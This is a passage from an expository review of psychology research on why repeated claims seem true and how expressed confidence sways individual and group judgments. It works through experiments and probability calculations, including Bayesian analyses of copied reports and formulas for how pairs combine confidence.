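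Silva and colleagues found that the reversal has limits. They trained 25 students with repetition instead of colour, making every false training statement a repeat and every true one new. The students got nearly all the easy statements right. But in the later test, they still called 62% of repeated statements true, compared with 54% of new ones. Another 20 students trained with colour did show a reversal, calling about 51% of pale statements true and 46% of clear ones.

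In a second experiment, which varied colour and repetition together, the lesson about colour did not carry over to repetition. Students who had learned that pale statements were true kept favouring both pale statements and repeated ones. They favoured repeated statements more strongly than did students who had learned to link clear print with truth. Silva and colleagues conclude that people can distinguish ease that comes from colour from ease that comes from repetition, and that one session can't easily undo a lifetime of finding repeated claims true.

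The students may also have learned a rule about colour rather than anything about ease. In the first experiment's test, those trained with colour took about 4.5 seconds on both pale and clear statements, so their timing gives no sign that the pale ones were harder to process. The best evidence against a simple colour rule is Unkelbach's finding that the lesson transferred to repetition, but the transfer disappeared when Silva and colleagues varied colour and repetition together. The reversal shows that people can quickly learn what a visible cue means, but it is weaker evidence that they can learn a new meaning for the feeling of ease.

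### Links in memory

Unkelbach and Sarah Rom later proposed a different explanation, called the referential theory. It holds that people judge a claim true when the things it mentions are linked in memory in a way that agrees with the claim. For someone who already knows of capybaras and marsupials, reading that the capybara is a marsupial links the two, and reading it again strengthens the link. Such links also make the claim easier to process, but according to the theory, this ease doesn't cause the belief.

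To separate the theories, an experimenter needs a claim that is easier to process but clashes with what is in memory. *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye* (Vogel, Silva and colleagues, 2020) describes one such test by Unkelbach and Rom. People first read "Othello was the last opera of Verdi" and later judged "Falstaff was the last opera of Verdi". Reading the first sentence sped up their processing of the second, because most of the words were the same. But they believed the second sentence less, and it is the true one. If speed reflects ease, the fluency account predicts the opposite.

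Udry and Barber, whose work Ye and colleagues discuss, similarly argue that repeating the things a claim mentions isn't enough to make the claim seem truer. Its meaning must also stay the same. By their account, someone who has read that capybaras eat marsupials shouldn't become more inclined to believe that capybaras are marsupials.

An older experiment is easier to explain by familiarity. According to Henderson, Begg, Armour and Kerr had people listen to bare topics, such as "hen's body temperature", before rating full statements, such as one putting the temperature at about 104 degrees Fahrenheit. People rated statements on familiar topics as truer, although they had heard no figures that could agree with the statements. The referential theory could also explain this result if hearing the topic activated a link between hens and body temperature.

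The table compares what the two theories predict for several changes to a claim.

| Change | Fluency account | Referential theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear print instead of faint | Belief rises | No change | Small rise or none |
| Similar claim that contradicts an earlier one | Belief rises if processing is faster | Belief falls | Processing faster, belief lower |
| Same claim in new words | Belief rises | Belief rises | Belief rises |
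| Training that ease means false | Effect of ease reverses | No obvious reason for a reversal | Reversal with colour, mixed results with repetition |

Vogel and colleagues defend the fluency account against the Verdi result. They argue that response times reflect both how easy a sentence is to see and how easy it is to understand, and that only ease of understanding has much effect on whether a claim seems true. Understanding a claim includes fitting it to what the reader already knows. A person who remembers the Othello sentence might therefore see the words of the Falstaff sentence quickly and still find the claim hard to accept.

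This saves the fluency account but makes it much harder to distinguish from its rival. If "ease" includes how well a claim fits with memory, both theories predict that people will believe claims that fit. Testing them against each other would then require a measure of that ease independent of response times and truth ratings. Ye and colleagues treat the theories as compatible, and both may well be partly right.

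### Ease of seeing and ease of understanding

Psychologists call the ease of seeing or hearing something perceptual fluency, and the ease of grasping its meaning conceptual fluency. Vogel and colleagues tested whether people use the two differently. They had 264 people read trivia statements such as "The second of Gulliver's travels led to Brobdingnag". The participants then saw reworded versions of these statements along with new ones, half in high contrast and half in low. Because the old statements were reworded, repetition made their meaning familiar but not their appearance. Some participants rated how true each statement was and others how pretty it looked, both on six-point scales.

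In that experiment, people rating prettiness could have ignored the statements' meaning. In a second experiment, 102 people therefore saw each statement for five seconds and learned which question to answer only after it had disappeared. The table gives the average gains in points.

| | Repeated meaning | High contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Truth, first experiment | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Truth, second experiment | 0.82 | 0.24 |
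| Prettiness, first experiment | Not significant | 1.00 |
| Prettiness, second experiment | 0.16 | 1.28 |

Repetition increased perceived truth far more than contrast did, and the reverse held for perceived attractiveness. Vogel and colleagues conclude that people rely on the kind of ease that seems relevant to the question. They add that contrast may matter more for truth when people have no better cue.

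Repetition has a larger effect on truth ratings than colour contrast does, but a reviewer of Ye and colleagues' meta-analysis argues in its *Peer Review File* that this doesn't show conceptual fluency has a stronger effect than perceptual fluency. The repeated statements may have felt much easier to process than the high-contrast ones. A fair comparison would first adjust the two treatments until people reported the same feeling of ease from each.

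The prettiness ratings don't answer this objection. Changing the contrast moved them by a full point, which is a sizable effect, but contrast may affect looks directly. Pale letters on a background of nearly the same shade could be ugly however easy they are to read. The ratings therefore don't show how much easier the high-contrast statements felt. For a persuader the practical result is the same either way, since repeating a claim in new words increased belief more than printing it clearly did.

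### Readability scores

Readability formulas typically use counts of things like the words in a sentence and the syllables in a word to give a text a score or a school grade. They can't fully measure how easy the text feels to read, because that also depends on the reader and the setting.

Most of the experiments above changed how easy a sentence was to process without changing its readability score. A sentence gets the same score on its first and second reading, and in pale or dark type. The two sayings about alcohol also get the same score, because "reveals" and "unmasks" both have two syllables. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) found that people rated rhyming and plain versions of sayings as equally comprehensible but judged the rhyming ones more accurate. So comprehension ratings can also miss whatever makes rhyme persuasive.

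The score can also be misleading in the other direction. "The capybara swims. Tax is due in April. Marsupials have pouches." would score as very easy, though it has no clear point. A long explanation full of technical terms would score as hard, but a reader may follow it comfortably if each step leads to the next. So when researchers give a message written by AI a harder reading-level score, readers may still find it coherent and easy to follow.

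## Is it a mistake to trust what is familiar?

Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, argue that the illusory truth effect usually isn't an error, even though repetition adds no facts to a claim. They assume that most claims people meet are true. They add that people who are right about something all say the same thing, while people who are wrong can make many different errors, so a true claim should be repeated more often than any particular error. If so, familiarity predicts truth, and someone who relies on it will do better than someone who guesses.

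Reber and Unkelbach take their standard from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if the mental process behind it is reliable enough. They count a process as reliable enough if it does better than chance. The believer doesn't have to know why it works. In one experiment they describe, German students did better than American students at saying whether San Diego or San Antonio had more people. Many of the Germans had heard only of San Diego, so they picked it, and they were right. Foreign newspapers mention big cities more than small ones, which makes a recognised name a good clue to size.

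Reber and Unkelbach illustrate the argument with 100 claims that someone has heard before, 90 of them true. In an earlier experiment, 71 students called about 60% of repeated statements true. If people call 60% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones true, they judge 54 true claims and 4 false ones correctly, or 58% of the total. That is better than chance but far below the 90% they would get by believing every claim, so on these numbers people trust familiar claims too little.

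### Are familiar claims more often true?

The 90% figure is only an illustration, and Reber and Unkelbach say there is no direct evidence on what share of the claims people encounter are true. They cite a study of cancer information that found errors in under 2% of cases, both on Wikipedia and in a professionally maintained database. *Adaptive Intuitions in Complex Media Environments Shape Belief in Misinformation* (Orchinik, 2024) describes the news that most Americans consume as overwhelmingly true. But people also pick up claims from advertisements, gossip and campaign speeches, where the share of true claims could be much lower.

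Even a high share of true claims wouldn't justify the illusory truth effect, which is a difference between familiar claims and new ones. If 90% of new claims are true as well, familiarity tells us nothing. The same problem appears in Reber and Unkelbach's use of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) ÷ [P(fluent | true) × P(true) + P(fluent | false) × P(false)]

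Reber and Unkelbach consider only claims that a person has already met, and they assume that meeting a claim makes it equally fluent whether it is true or false. The fluency terms then cancel, leaving P(true | fluent) = P(true). Someone who ignored fluency and believed whatever they had met before would do just as well. Reber and Unkelbach accept that their analysis doesn't justify disbelieving new claims.

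A reviewer of their paper made a calculation that does include new claims. Suppose one in a thousand of all possible statements is true, and a third of the true statements have become fluent but only one in a thousand of the false ones. A fluent statement then has a 25% chance of being true. It is still probably false, but it is 250 times as likely to be true as a statement picked at random from all possible statements. The increase comes entirely from the assumption that true statements become fluent much more often than false ones.

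The defence therefore depends on true claims being repeated more consistently than errors. Reber and Unkelbach's example is the height of the Great Pyramid, which has one true value and any number of false ones. They add that speakers mostly try to say what they believe, and that true statements fit together, which makes them easier to process. These are good reasons to expect a link between repetition and truth, but they don't measure it.

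Reber and Unkelbach also allow an exception for a specific falsehood that has become established. If one guidebook prints the wrong height and ten others copy it, readers will see the same wrong figure repeatedly. News coverage can also make familiarity a poor guide to the facts, even when every report is accurate. In a study they cite, stomach cancer killed about five times as many people as homicide did, but the media covered homicide far more.

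### When the source is usually right

Orchinik, Rand and Bhui make the defence more precise in *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*. Their model calculates how likely a statement is to be true from its plausibility, the number of times a source has made it, the source's credibility, and the numbers of true and false statements the source could have made. They conclude that people should believe a statement more when it is repeated by a source that is credible but sometimes makes errors.

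A simplified version shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a source could make ten true statements and ten false ones about a subject, and picks one independently each time it speaks. If it tells the truth 75% of the time, each true statement has a 7.5% chance of coming up and each false one a 2.5% chance. Each time a listener hears a statement, the odds that it is true triple. The table gives the probability that a statement is true after one, two and three hearings, starting from even odds.

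| How often the source is right | One hearing | Two hearings | Three hearings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 75% of the time | 75% | 90% | 96% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 25% of the time | 25% | 10% | 4% |

Hearing a claim again from an infallible source should not increase belief in it, because the first hearing already establishes that it is true. If the source is usually wrong, repetition should lower belief.

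The last row depends on the source having as many true statements as false ones to choose from. If there were ten true statements and ninety false ones, a source that was right only a quarter of the time would still repeat each true statement three times as often as each false one. A statement's probability of being true would rise from 25% after one hearing to 50% after two. Repetition by an unreliable source is evidence against a statement only if the source keeps returning to the same falsehoods.

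Orchinik and colleagues tested the model's prediction about poor sources in a preregistered online experiment with 4,947 people. In the exposure phase, participants saw 16 news headlines and answered questions about liking, commenting on and sharing them. Twelve of the headlines were true for one group, and four were true for the other. Everyone then rated their belief in 18 headlines on a 100-point scale, including three true and three false headlines from the exposure phase.

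*The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* reports that repetition raised belief substantially less when most of the headlines were false, and that most people in that condition showed no illusory truth effect. It also identifies a strategy of believing repeated headlines less. A second experiment, with 2,484 people, used statements from Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Participants' trust in the speaker predicted the effect of repetition better than anything else the researchers measured, including the statement's plausibility.

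The study by Orchinik and colleagues is the best evidence that people adjust their trust in repetition to the quality of the source, although the effects were small. In the first experiment, the average gain from repetition ranged from 0.8 to 3.8 points out of 100, depending on the set of headlines. Individual scores were very noisy because each person saw only six repeated headlines, which makes the finding that most people showed no effect less striking. If the true effect were nil, about half of the scores would fall at or below zero by chance.

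The adjustment also did not necessarily make anyone more accurate. In the mostly false group, half of the repeated headlines in the test were true, compared with a quarter of the new ones. Familiarity was therefore a sign of truth in that test, so people who lowered their ratings of familiar headlines were making a mistake there, even though their reaction was sensible given the feed as a whole.

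### Can people tell how much of what they see is true?

The meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues seems to contradict this experiment. Across 339 effects, the share of true statements in a study had no detectable influence on the illusory truth effect. Hedges' g was an estimated 0.02 lower in a study with only true statements than in one with only false ones (95% interval for the difference: −0.39 to 0.35).

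That interval is wide. Orchinik and colleagues compared feeds that were 25% and 75% true, a difference of half the full range, so the interval for their comparison runs from about −0.20 to 0.18. The upper end is nearly half the average effect of 0.37, so the meta-analysis can't rule out a moderate effect of the environment. It also covers only single exposures, whereas Orchinik and colleagues used three rounds.

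A more important difference is whether participants could learn what share of the statements were false. Most experiments in the meta-analysis used obscure trivia. Someone who reads forty such statements without feedback can't tell whether ten or thirty are false, and so has no reason to adjust their judgments. Headlines are easier to judge. In the experiments in *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation*, people saw news feeds that were mostly true or mostly false, and made more and faster errors on whichever kind of headline was rarer. They had evidently learned the share, and their expectations partly persisted afterwards.

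Ye and colleagues found that when experimenters explicitly marked a source as unreliable, people rated its repeated statements as less true than new ones, with an average effect of −0.73 across 16 comparisons.

But people don't always use what they know. In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (2025), Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues showed 60 statements about invented brands to 527 people. They labelled some as advertising, with bright red frames, and others as the results of scientific studies. Advertising made up 20% of the statements for one group and 60% for the other. Repetition raised belief in both groups, and the gains did not differ significantly. In an earlier experiment with a very similar design, people who had seen mostly advertisements were more likely to guess that a statement came from one, so they had registered how common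 advertising was. Bell and colleagues conclude that people don't spontaneously use this knowledge when judging truth.

Part of the explanation may be that participants didn't consider the advertisements especially false. They rated advertised statements only slightly lower than the other repeated statements, and the difference fell just short of significance. If an advertisement seems nearly as believable as a study, a feed full of advertisements gives people little reason to distrust what is familiar. Together, the experiments suggest that people adjust when falsehood is obvious or someone points it out, but may not when the source is merely biased.

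### Three reports, or one report three times

The simplified model assumed that the source made a new choice about what to say each time it spoke, so every repetition was new evidence. But much of what people hear repeatedly is copied, and the weight of copies as evidence has to be calculated differently.

Suppose there is a rumour that a local factory will close, and you think it as likely to be true as false. A neighbour then tells you it is true. She would be 1.5 times as likely to say so if the factory were closing as if it weren't, so her report has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Multiplying your even odds by 1.5 gives odds of 3 to 2, or a 60% probability that the rumour is true.

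If two more neighbours tell you the same thing, and each found out separately and is as reliable as the first, the odds become 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 to 1, which is a probability of 77%. But if the other two are only repeating what the first neighbour said, and would have done so whether or not it was true, you have heard one report three times, and the probability should stay at 60%.

The precise error is to treat copies as independent reports, which here would add 17 percentage points of belief without any new evidence. People who pass on a rumour sometimes check it first, so cases between pure copying and independent reporting are common. If each of the two copiers were 1.1 times as likely to repeat a true rumour as a false one, the right degree of belief would be about 64%.

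People only partly make the error of treating repetitions as independent reports. In Hassan and Barber's second experiment, participants who treated all 27 showings of a trivia statement as independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would have become almost certain it was true. Their belief levelled off well short of certainty, though the later showings still raised it somewhat. People can't tell from a feeling of familiarity alone whether they heard a claim from several witnesses or from one witness several times.

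Perhaps people aren't weighing reports at all. *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026) proposes that people judge a claim from a limited sample of the statements that come to mind, and that repeated, recent and emotional statements come to mind too often. In its formula, the weight of repetition grows with the logarithm of the number of repeats, much like Hassan and Barber's curve. On this account, the illusory truth effect is a side effect of saving mental effort. Relying on such a sample may be reasonable given people's limited mental capacity, but copying a claim doesn't make it more likely to be true.

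### Who controls the repetition

Familiarity is a good guide to truth only if the truth of a claim affects how often people hear it. The defence of trusting what is familiar therefore fails when whoever controls the repetition gains from being believed. A company that profits when people think its crisps are healthy will repeat the claim as often as its budget allows, whether or not it is true. Each further advertisement then has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it is no evidence for or against the claim. Reber and Unkelbach name marketing and political campaigns as exceptions to their argument. They also mention authoritarian governments, which keep true claims unfamiliar by suppressing them.

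Such a persuader can also disguise the copies, for example by having an AI system write one report in many voices. Judging the source's credibility separately may not help much either, because repetition can affect that judgment too. According to *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025), people find a source more credible when it repeats its statements. In the microcredit experiment, however, repetition made readers trust the speaker less, so a persuader can't count on it to increase credibility.

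The defenders' best reply is that we should judge a habit by its results over a whole life. Suppose someone has heard 900 true claims and 100 false ones, and familiarity raises the chance of accepting each from 50% to 60%. They accept 90 more true claims and 10 more false ones, so they make 80 fewer mistakes. If they gave up the habit to guard against advertisers, they would lose far more true beliefs than false ones, and they couldn't check every claim instead. Orchinik and colleagues can add that many people drop the habit when a source is bad enough.

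This is a good defence of the habit, but it assumes, as Reber and Unkelbach do, that every mistake does equal harm. Persuaders choose to repeat falsehoods that affect what people buy, how they vote or which treatment they take, while many of the truths that familiarity helps people accept are trivial, such as the height of a pyramid. In this example, the habit is harmful overall if the average false belief does more than nine times as much harm as the average true belief does good.

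## What does expressed confidence do to persuasion and to group judgment?

A listener who can't check a claim can still judge it by how sure the speaker sounds. This confidence heuristic works only if people who know more tend to express more confidence, and listeners give more weight to those who sound surer.

Thomas and McFadyen introduced the heuristic in 1995 as a mathematical theory, without experiments. In 2004, Price and Stone, unaware of that paper, gave the same name to people's assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is more often right. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) trace this history in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* and report the first experiments to test both links together.

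They illustrate the idea with two friends choosing a restaurant. Ava's sister has eaten at both places and told her that one is much better, while Ben knows nothing about either. The friends want to eat together, and both would prefer the better restaurant. If Ava sounds sure, Ben should go along with her even if she gives no reason. Thomas and McFadyen showed that when people want the same outcome but know different things, following the more confident person reliably leads them to the best joint choice. This works only if most speakers sound as sure as their information warrants.

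### Pairs in which one partner knows more

In the first experiment by Pulford and colleagues, 28 pairs of students tried to pick out a suspect from nine photographs. Each partner had a computer-made likeness of the suspect that the other couldn't see. On most trials, one partner's likeness closely resembled one of the photographs and the other's resembled none of them. The partners took turns having the good likeness. They talked for up to two minutes and then each chose a face. They earned 40 pence each if both chose the right face, 20 pence each if both chose the same wrong face, and nothing if they chose different faces.

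The pair settled on the better-informed partner's choice on 61% of these trials, settled on the other partner's choice on 32%, and disagreed on the remaining 7%. In a pilot study, people who worked alone with a poor likeness had chosen the right face only 7% of the time. After talking to a better-informed partner, they chose it 60% of the time. People with a good likeness did worse after talking, choosing the right face on 66% of trials compared with 73% when alone.

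The second experiment used a simpler task, in which the 41 pairs had to say which of two shapes was closer in size to a target shape. One partner saw a target that nearly matched one of the two, and the other saw a target halfway between them. The better-informed partner now prevailed on 86% of trials and the other on 8%. Pulford and colleagues suggest that the faces had given people plenty to discuss, such as ears and hairstyles, while with shapes they could say little except which one they thought was closer and how sure they felt.

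In the third experiment, some of the 39 pairs discussed the shapes face to face, and the others exchanged instant messages from separate rooms. Pulford and colleagues found no significant difference between the two, although they had expected messages to work less well without tone of voice, facial expression or gesture. The better-informed partner prevailed on 85% of trials overall, often after an exchange of three or four words.

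Timing may partly explain who persuaded whom. The better-informed partner suggested an answer first on 73% of trials. People who suggested answers first more often persuaded their partners more often, even when their own information was poor. Among poorly informed people, those with dominant personalities were also more persuasive.

These experiments fit the confidence heuristic, but they varied what people knew, not how sure they sounded. Better-informed people reported more confidence (84 versus 68 out of 100 in the second experiment), but they gave these ratings after the discussion. The results therefore can't separate the effect of sounding sure from the effect of answering quickly or, with the faces, of describing a useful detail such as an earring. The payments also rewarded agreement itself, so a student who privately doubted a partner's answer could still expect to earn more by copying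 it.

### Why common interests matter

Ava has no reason to exaggerate, because she would have to eat the bad meal too. A used-car dealer who promises that a car will last five more years does have a reason, so Pulford and colleagues expect customers to discount the dealer's confidence. Their experiments didn't test this, because the two people in each pair had the same interests.

Suppose half of all speakers know enough about a question with two possible answers to be right 90% of the time, and the other half are guessing. If only the informed speakers sound confident, a confident answer is right 90% of the time and a hesitant one 50%. If the guessers learn to sound confident too, a confident answer is right only 70% of the time, which is what a listener could have expected without hearing anyone's tone of voice.

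The listener responds to confidence the same way in both cases. In the first, confidence helps true claims more than false ones because informed speakers are more often right. In the second, it helps true and false claims about equally. The change came entirely from the speakers, just as a persuader can make familiarity uninformative about truth by repeating falsehoods.

### Catching a confident speaker in error

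Listeners can defend themselves by finding out how often a speaker is right. They can then judge the speaker's calibration, which is how closely confidence matches accuracy. A well-calibrated adviser is right about 80% of the time when claiming to be 80% sure.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested whether this defence works. In their first study, accurate advisers benefited from showing confidence, but people gave low credibility ratings to advisers who were confident and inaccurate. In the second, information about accuracy was either unavailable or costly, and confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were accurate. People were also less interested in buying an adviser's record when the adviser was more confident, so a confident tone can discourage people from checking whether the confidence is justified.

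Tenney and colleagues had earlier found that people tend to distrust confident testimony that proves unreliable. Pulford and colleagues summarise this research as showing that listeners usually presume that confidence reflects accuracy, then change their minds if feedback shows that the speaker is poorly calibrated. This correction depends on getting feedback. Someone who hires a weather forecaster will soon know whether the forecasts are accurate, but someone who reads a stranger's post or an AI system's answer about ancient history may never find out whether it was right.

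People may still learn something about an adviser without feedback. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2020), 46 people judged which of two briefly shown boxes contained more dots. After each judgment, they heard one of four recorded advisers give an opinion that began or ended with "I'm sure" or "I think", and they could then revise their answer. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%. Within each pair, both advisers said "I'm sure" equally often, but one was always right when sure, while the other's confidence was unrelated to accuracy.

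Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers. Across both groups, participants rated the accurate advisers and the calibrated ones higher, and feedback did not significantly change this. Pescetelli and Yeung conclude that people can learn which advisers have these qualities without feedback. The evidence is not very strong, because each group had only 23 people. In the group without feedback, neither preference quite reached significance.

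Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people do this by noticing how often an adviser agrees with them. If a listener is right with probability a, an adviser is right with probability b, and their errors are independent, then on a question with two possible answers:

probability of agreeing = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

A listener who is right 70% of the time will agree with the better advisers on 62% of questions and with the worse ones on 54%, so a 20-point gap in accuracy shrinks to an 8-point gap in agreement. If she is right on 90% of the questions she feels confident about, she will agree with the better advisers on 74% of those and with the worse ones on 58%, a gap of 16 points. It therefore makes sense for her to judge advisers mainly by their answers to questions on which she is already sure.

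This method fails when people share the same errors. Two people who have read the same false story will agree about it with great confidence, and each will conclude that the other is reliable. In later experiments, Pescetelli and Yeung made advisers' errors overlap with participants' own, and found that participants without feedback then trusted advisers differently from those who had it.

### Sincere overconfidence

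A speaker who sounds surer than the evidence allows may sincerely believe the claim. In 2011, von Hippel and Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves partly to persuade others. Someone who believes an inflated claim doesn't have to keep track of two versions of the facts and shows no signs of lying.

Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Strategically delusional*, tested this with about 600 people online, who took a 30-question general-knowledge quiz. Half then wrote an essay to convince reviewers that they had done well, and afterward estimated their own scores. The other half estimated their scores first and then wrote the essay. Participants could earn money for success at each task, and learned about the second task only after finishing the first.

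Both groups got about 24 questions right, including one attention-check question. The people who had to persuade first thought they had got 23.2 right on average, and the others thought 22.5. So the "overconfidence" of those who persuaded first was mostly that they underestimated themselves less than the others did. The pattern was clearer when Soldà and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with 100 students in a laboratory. The students who had to persuade first overestimated their scores by 1.3 questions, while the others underestimated theirs by 1.6.

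Some participants could pick ten of their own answers and find out whether these were right. Online, those about to persuade others had got 80% of their chosen answers right, compared with 67% for those about to estimate their scores. The difference arose because the estimators, who had a reason to be accurate, checked answers they were more likely to have got wrong. The persuaders' chosen answers were no better than their overall results. In the laboratory, however, the persuaders chose answers that were more often right than their answers overall, by 12 percentage points.

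Soldà and colleagues also estimated whether the added confidence persuaded reviewers. In the combined data from people who chose their own feedback, each extra question that a writer believed they had got right raised the reviewers' estimate by about 0.6 of a question. This calculation assumes that the order of the tasks affected reviewers only through the writers' confidence, an assumption that Soldà and colleagues call restrictive. People who have just been paid to be accurate may write more cautious essays for reasons other than their confidence. The writers also estimated their scores after writing their essays, so arguing that they had done well may have convinced them.

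The results on belief are stronger than those on persuasion. If the results on belief hold more widely, confidence can be a less useful cue even when speakers are honest, because wanting to persuade changes what they believe.

Overconfidence can also leave both sides with less. In *Absolute Versus Relative Success*, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2021) had pairs drawn from 298 students bargain over a prize they had earned together. Imperfect information about their contributions made some students more confident than others. Highly confident bargainers did better than their partners but took home less money overall.

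### How two people can combine their confidence

When two people must make a joint decision, they can use confidence for a different purpose, to tell each other when to take the lead. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues studied this with a visual task in *Optimally interacting minds* (2010). Two people each saw two very brief displays of striped patches, and one patch in one of the displays had slightly stronger contrast than the rest. Each person privately decided which display contained that patch. If they disagreed, they talked until they agreed on an answer.

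Bahrami and colleagues measured each person's sensitivity, s, by how sharply their answers changed as the difference in contrast grew. Someone with a higher s can detect smaller differences. The researchers then derived four formulas for how sensitive a pair could be, depending on what the partners could tell each other. The table applies these formulas to a pair of equal partners and a pair of very unequal ones.

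| What the partners share | Sensitivity of the pair | Partners at 1 and 1 | Partners at 1 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only their answers, with a coin toss to settle disagreements | (s1 + s2)/2 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Their answers, and knowledge of who is usually right | The larger of s1 and s2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Their confidence on each trial | (s1 + s2)/√2 | 1.41 | 0.92 |
| What each saw and how reliable it was | √(s1² + s2²) | 1.41 | 1.04 |

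The third row is the confidence-sharing formula. As *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* sets it out, each partner shares the difference they saw divided by the noise in their own vision, meaning the random variation in what they see from one look to the next. Suppose the true difference is d. Measured in this way, a person's confidence averages s × d, and it varies around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The partners add their confidence together, counting it as positive for one display and negative for the other, and choose whichever display the total favours. The total averages (s1 + s2) × d. Its standard deviation is √2, because the variances of independent noise add up and 1 + 1 = 2. Dividing the signal by the noise gives the pair's sensitivity:

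s_pair = (s1 + s2)/√2

Adding a second person always multiplies the noise by 1.41. An equally sensitive partner doubles the signal, so the pair is 2/1.41 = 1.41 times as sensitive as either person alone. A partner with 0.3 times the stronger partner's sensitivity multiplies the signal by only 1.3, so the pair is 1.3/1.41 = 0.92 times as sensitive as the stronger partner alone. The pair does as well as the stronger partner alone when the weaker partner's sensitivity is √2 − 1, or about 0.41, of the stronger one's.

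Suppose a person with a sensitivity of 1 judges a certain contrast difference correctly 84% of the time. Two such people who share their confidence would be right 92% of the time. If one of them instead had a sensitivity of 0.3, and so was right 62% of the time alone, the pair would be right 82% of the time.

Real pairs behaved much as the formula predicts. In the first experiment, 15 pairs with fairly similar sensitivities did better together than their better member did alone. In the second, Bahrami and colleagues secretly added noise to the displays, sometimes for only one partner. When the noise made the partners unequal, pairs no longer beat the better partner. When one partner was less than 0.4 times as sensitive as the other, most pairs did worse than the better partner alone. Each experiment had only 11 to 15 pairs, so the formula may be only roughly right.

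Two more experiments tested discussion and feedback separately. When partners could see each other's answers and learn which were correct, but couldn't discuss them, they did no better than the more accurate partner alone. When they could talk but never learned the correct answers, they did better than that partner. This seems to conflict with the studies of advisers, where people needed feedback to resist confident errors. The results probably differ because the partners in Bahrami's experiments both wanted the right answer, so neither had anything to gain by sounding surer than they were.

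A pair with sensitivities of 1 and 0.3 could avoid the loss, and raise its joint sensitivity to 1.04, by giving the weaker partner's confidence 0.3 times as much weight as the stronger partner's. People don't usually do this. Mahmoodi and colleagues (2015) studied pairs in Denmark, Iran and China and found that partners gave each other's opinions nearly equal weight even when one was much better at the task, and even after feedback showed them the gap. They called this the equality bias.

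People also mean different things by the same expression of confidence. "Fairly sure" may mean 60% from one person and 90% from another, and *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* notes that numerical ratings vary in the same way. Someone who always sounds sure could then dominate a joint decision without being right more often. Partners can reduce this problem through confidence matching, where their confidence levels become more alike as they work together.

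Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2026), in *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, studied confidence matching in 105 pairs who answered general-knowledge questions. Partners matched confidence quickly whether they talked or only saw each other's answers and ratings. Matching predicted gains in accuracy only when they couldn't talk. Discussion produced the most accurate answers overall, but matching didn't explain why. Perhaps people who can ask a partner for reasons rely less on comparing how sure they each feel.

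Working together also made people more confident. Blanchard and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which pairs became more confident without becoming more accurate, so a pair's shared certainty isn't strong evidence that they are right.

### When most people are wrong

Bahrami's pairs benefited from sharing confidence because the surer partner was usually the one who was right. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, showed that the benefit doesn't require conversation and depends on the question.

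Koriat tested people individually on several tasks, then paired them only in the analysis. He adjusted the confidence ratings so that the answers of generally more confident people wouldn't always be chosen. For each question, he then took the answer of whichever partner had been more confident. One task was the same as in Bahrami and colleagues' study. The others asked which of two irregular lines was longer and which of two shapes had the larger area. Koriat separated the line and shape questions that most people answered correctly from those that most people got wrong. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

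| | Better partner overall | Worse partner overall | More confident answer | Less confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast task | 67.8 | 67.0 | 69.9 | 64.9 |
| Lines, most people right | 81.6 | 80.6 | 85.0 | 77.1 |
| Lines, most people wrong | 25.0 | 26.3 | 17.1 | 34.2 |
| Shapes, most people right | 83.3 | 84.6 | 86.7 | 81.3 |
| Shapes, most people wrong | 28.1 | 24.1 | 22.5 | 29.7 |

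Choosing the more confident partner's answer improved accuracy on questions that most people got right but reduced it on those that most got wrong. On the misleading lines and shapes, this rule did worse than either partner alone, and choosing the less confident answer worked best.

Koriat's explanation is that people feel more confident when the clues that come to mind agree, and that people with similar experience draw on similar clues. Suppose 70% of the clues that people have about the capital of Australia point to Sydney and 30% to Canberra, the right answer. Each person thinks of three clues, goes with the majority, and feels sure if all three agree. About 78% of people will then choose Sydney, and 44% of those will feel sure. Of the 22% who choose Canberra, only about 13% will feel sure. When a Sydney supporter meets a Canberra supporter and one is surer, the surer one will be the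 Sydney supporter more than five times out of six.

Everyone's confidence in this example honestly reflects the clues they have, but it favors the wrong answer because the clues do. Koriat includes illusory truth among the cases in which people's shared beliefs depart from the facts. If repetition has made a falsehood feel familiar to most people, those who believe it may well be more confident than those who don't. A listener who then defers to the most confident person would be adding one unreliable cue, confidence, to another, familiarity.

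Conversation could in principle correct such mistakes. Koriat, in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2015), tested this with 40 pairs of students who judged the lines individually and then discussed each one until they agreed. Another 40 pairs judged true-or-false statements about geography. A typical misleading statement was "Lima, Peru is west of Miami, Florida". It is false, but people tend to picture South America directly below North America.

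In both experiments, discussion improved accuracy where most people had been right and reduced it where most had been wrong. With the lines, the two effects cancelled out, and accuracy was about 57% before and after discussion. The students didn't notice the harm, and when two of them settled on a wrong answer about a misleading pair of lines, their average confidence rose from 72% to 80%.

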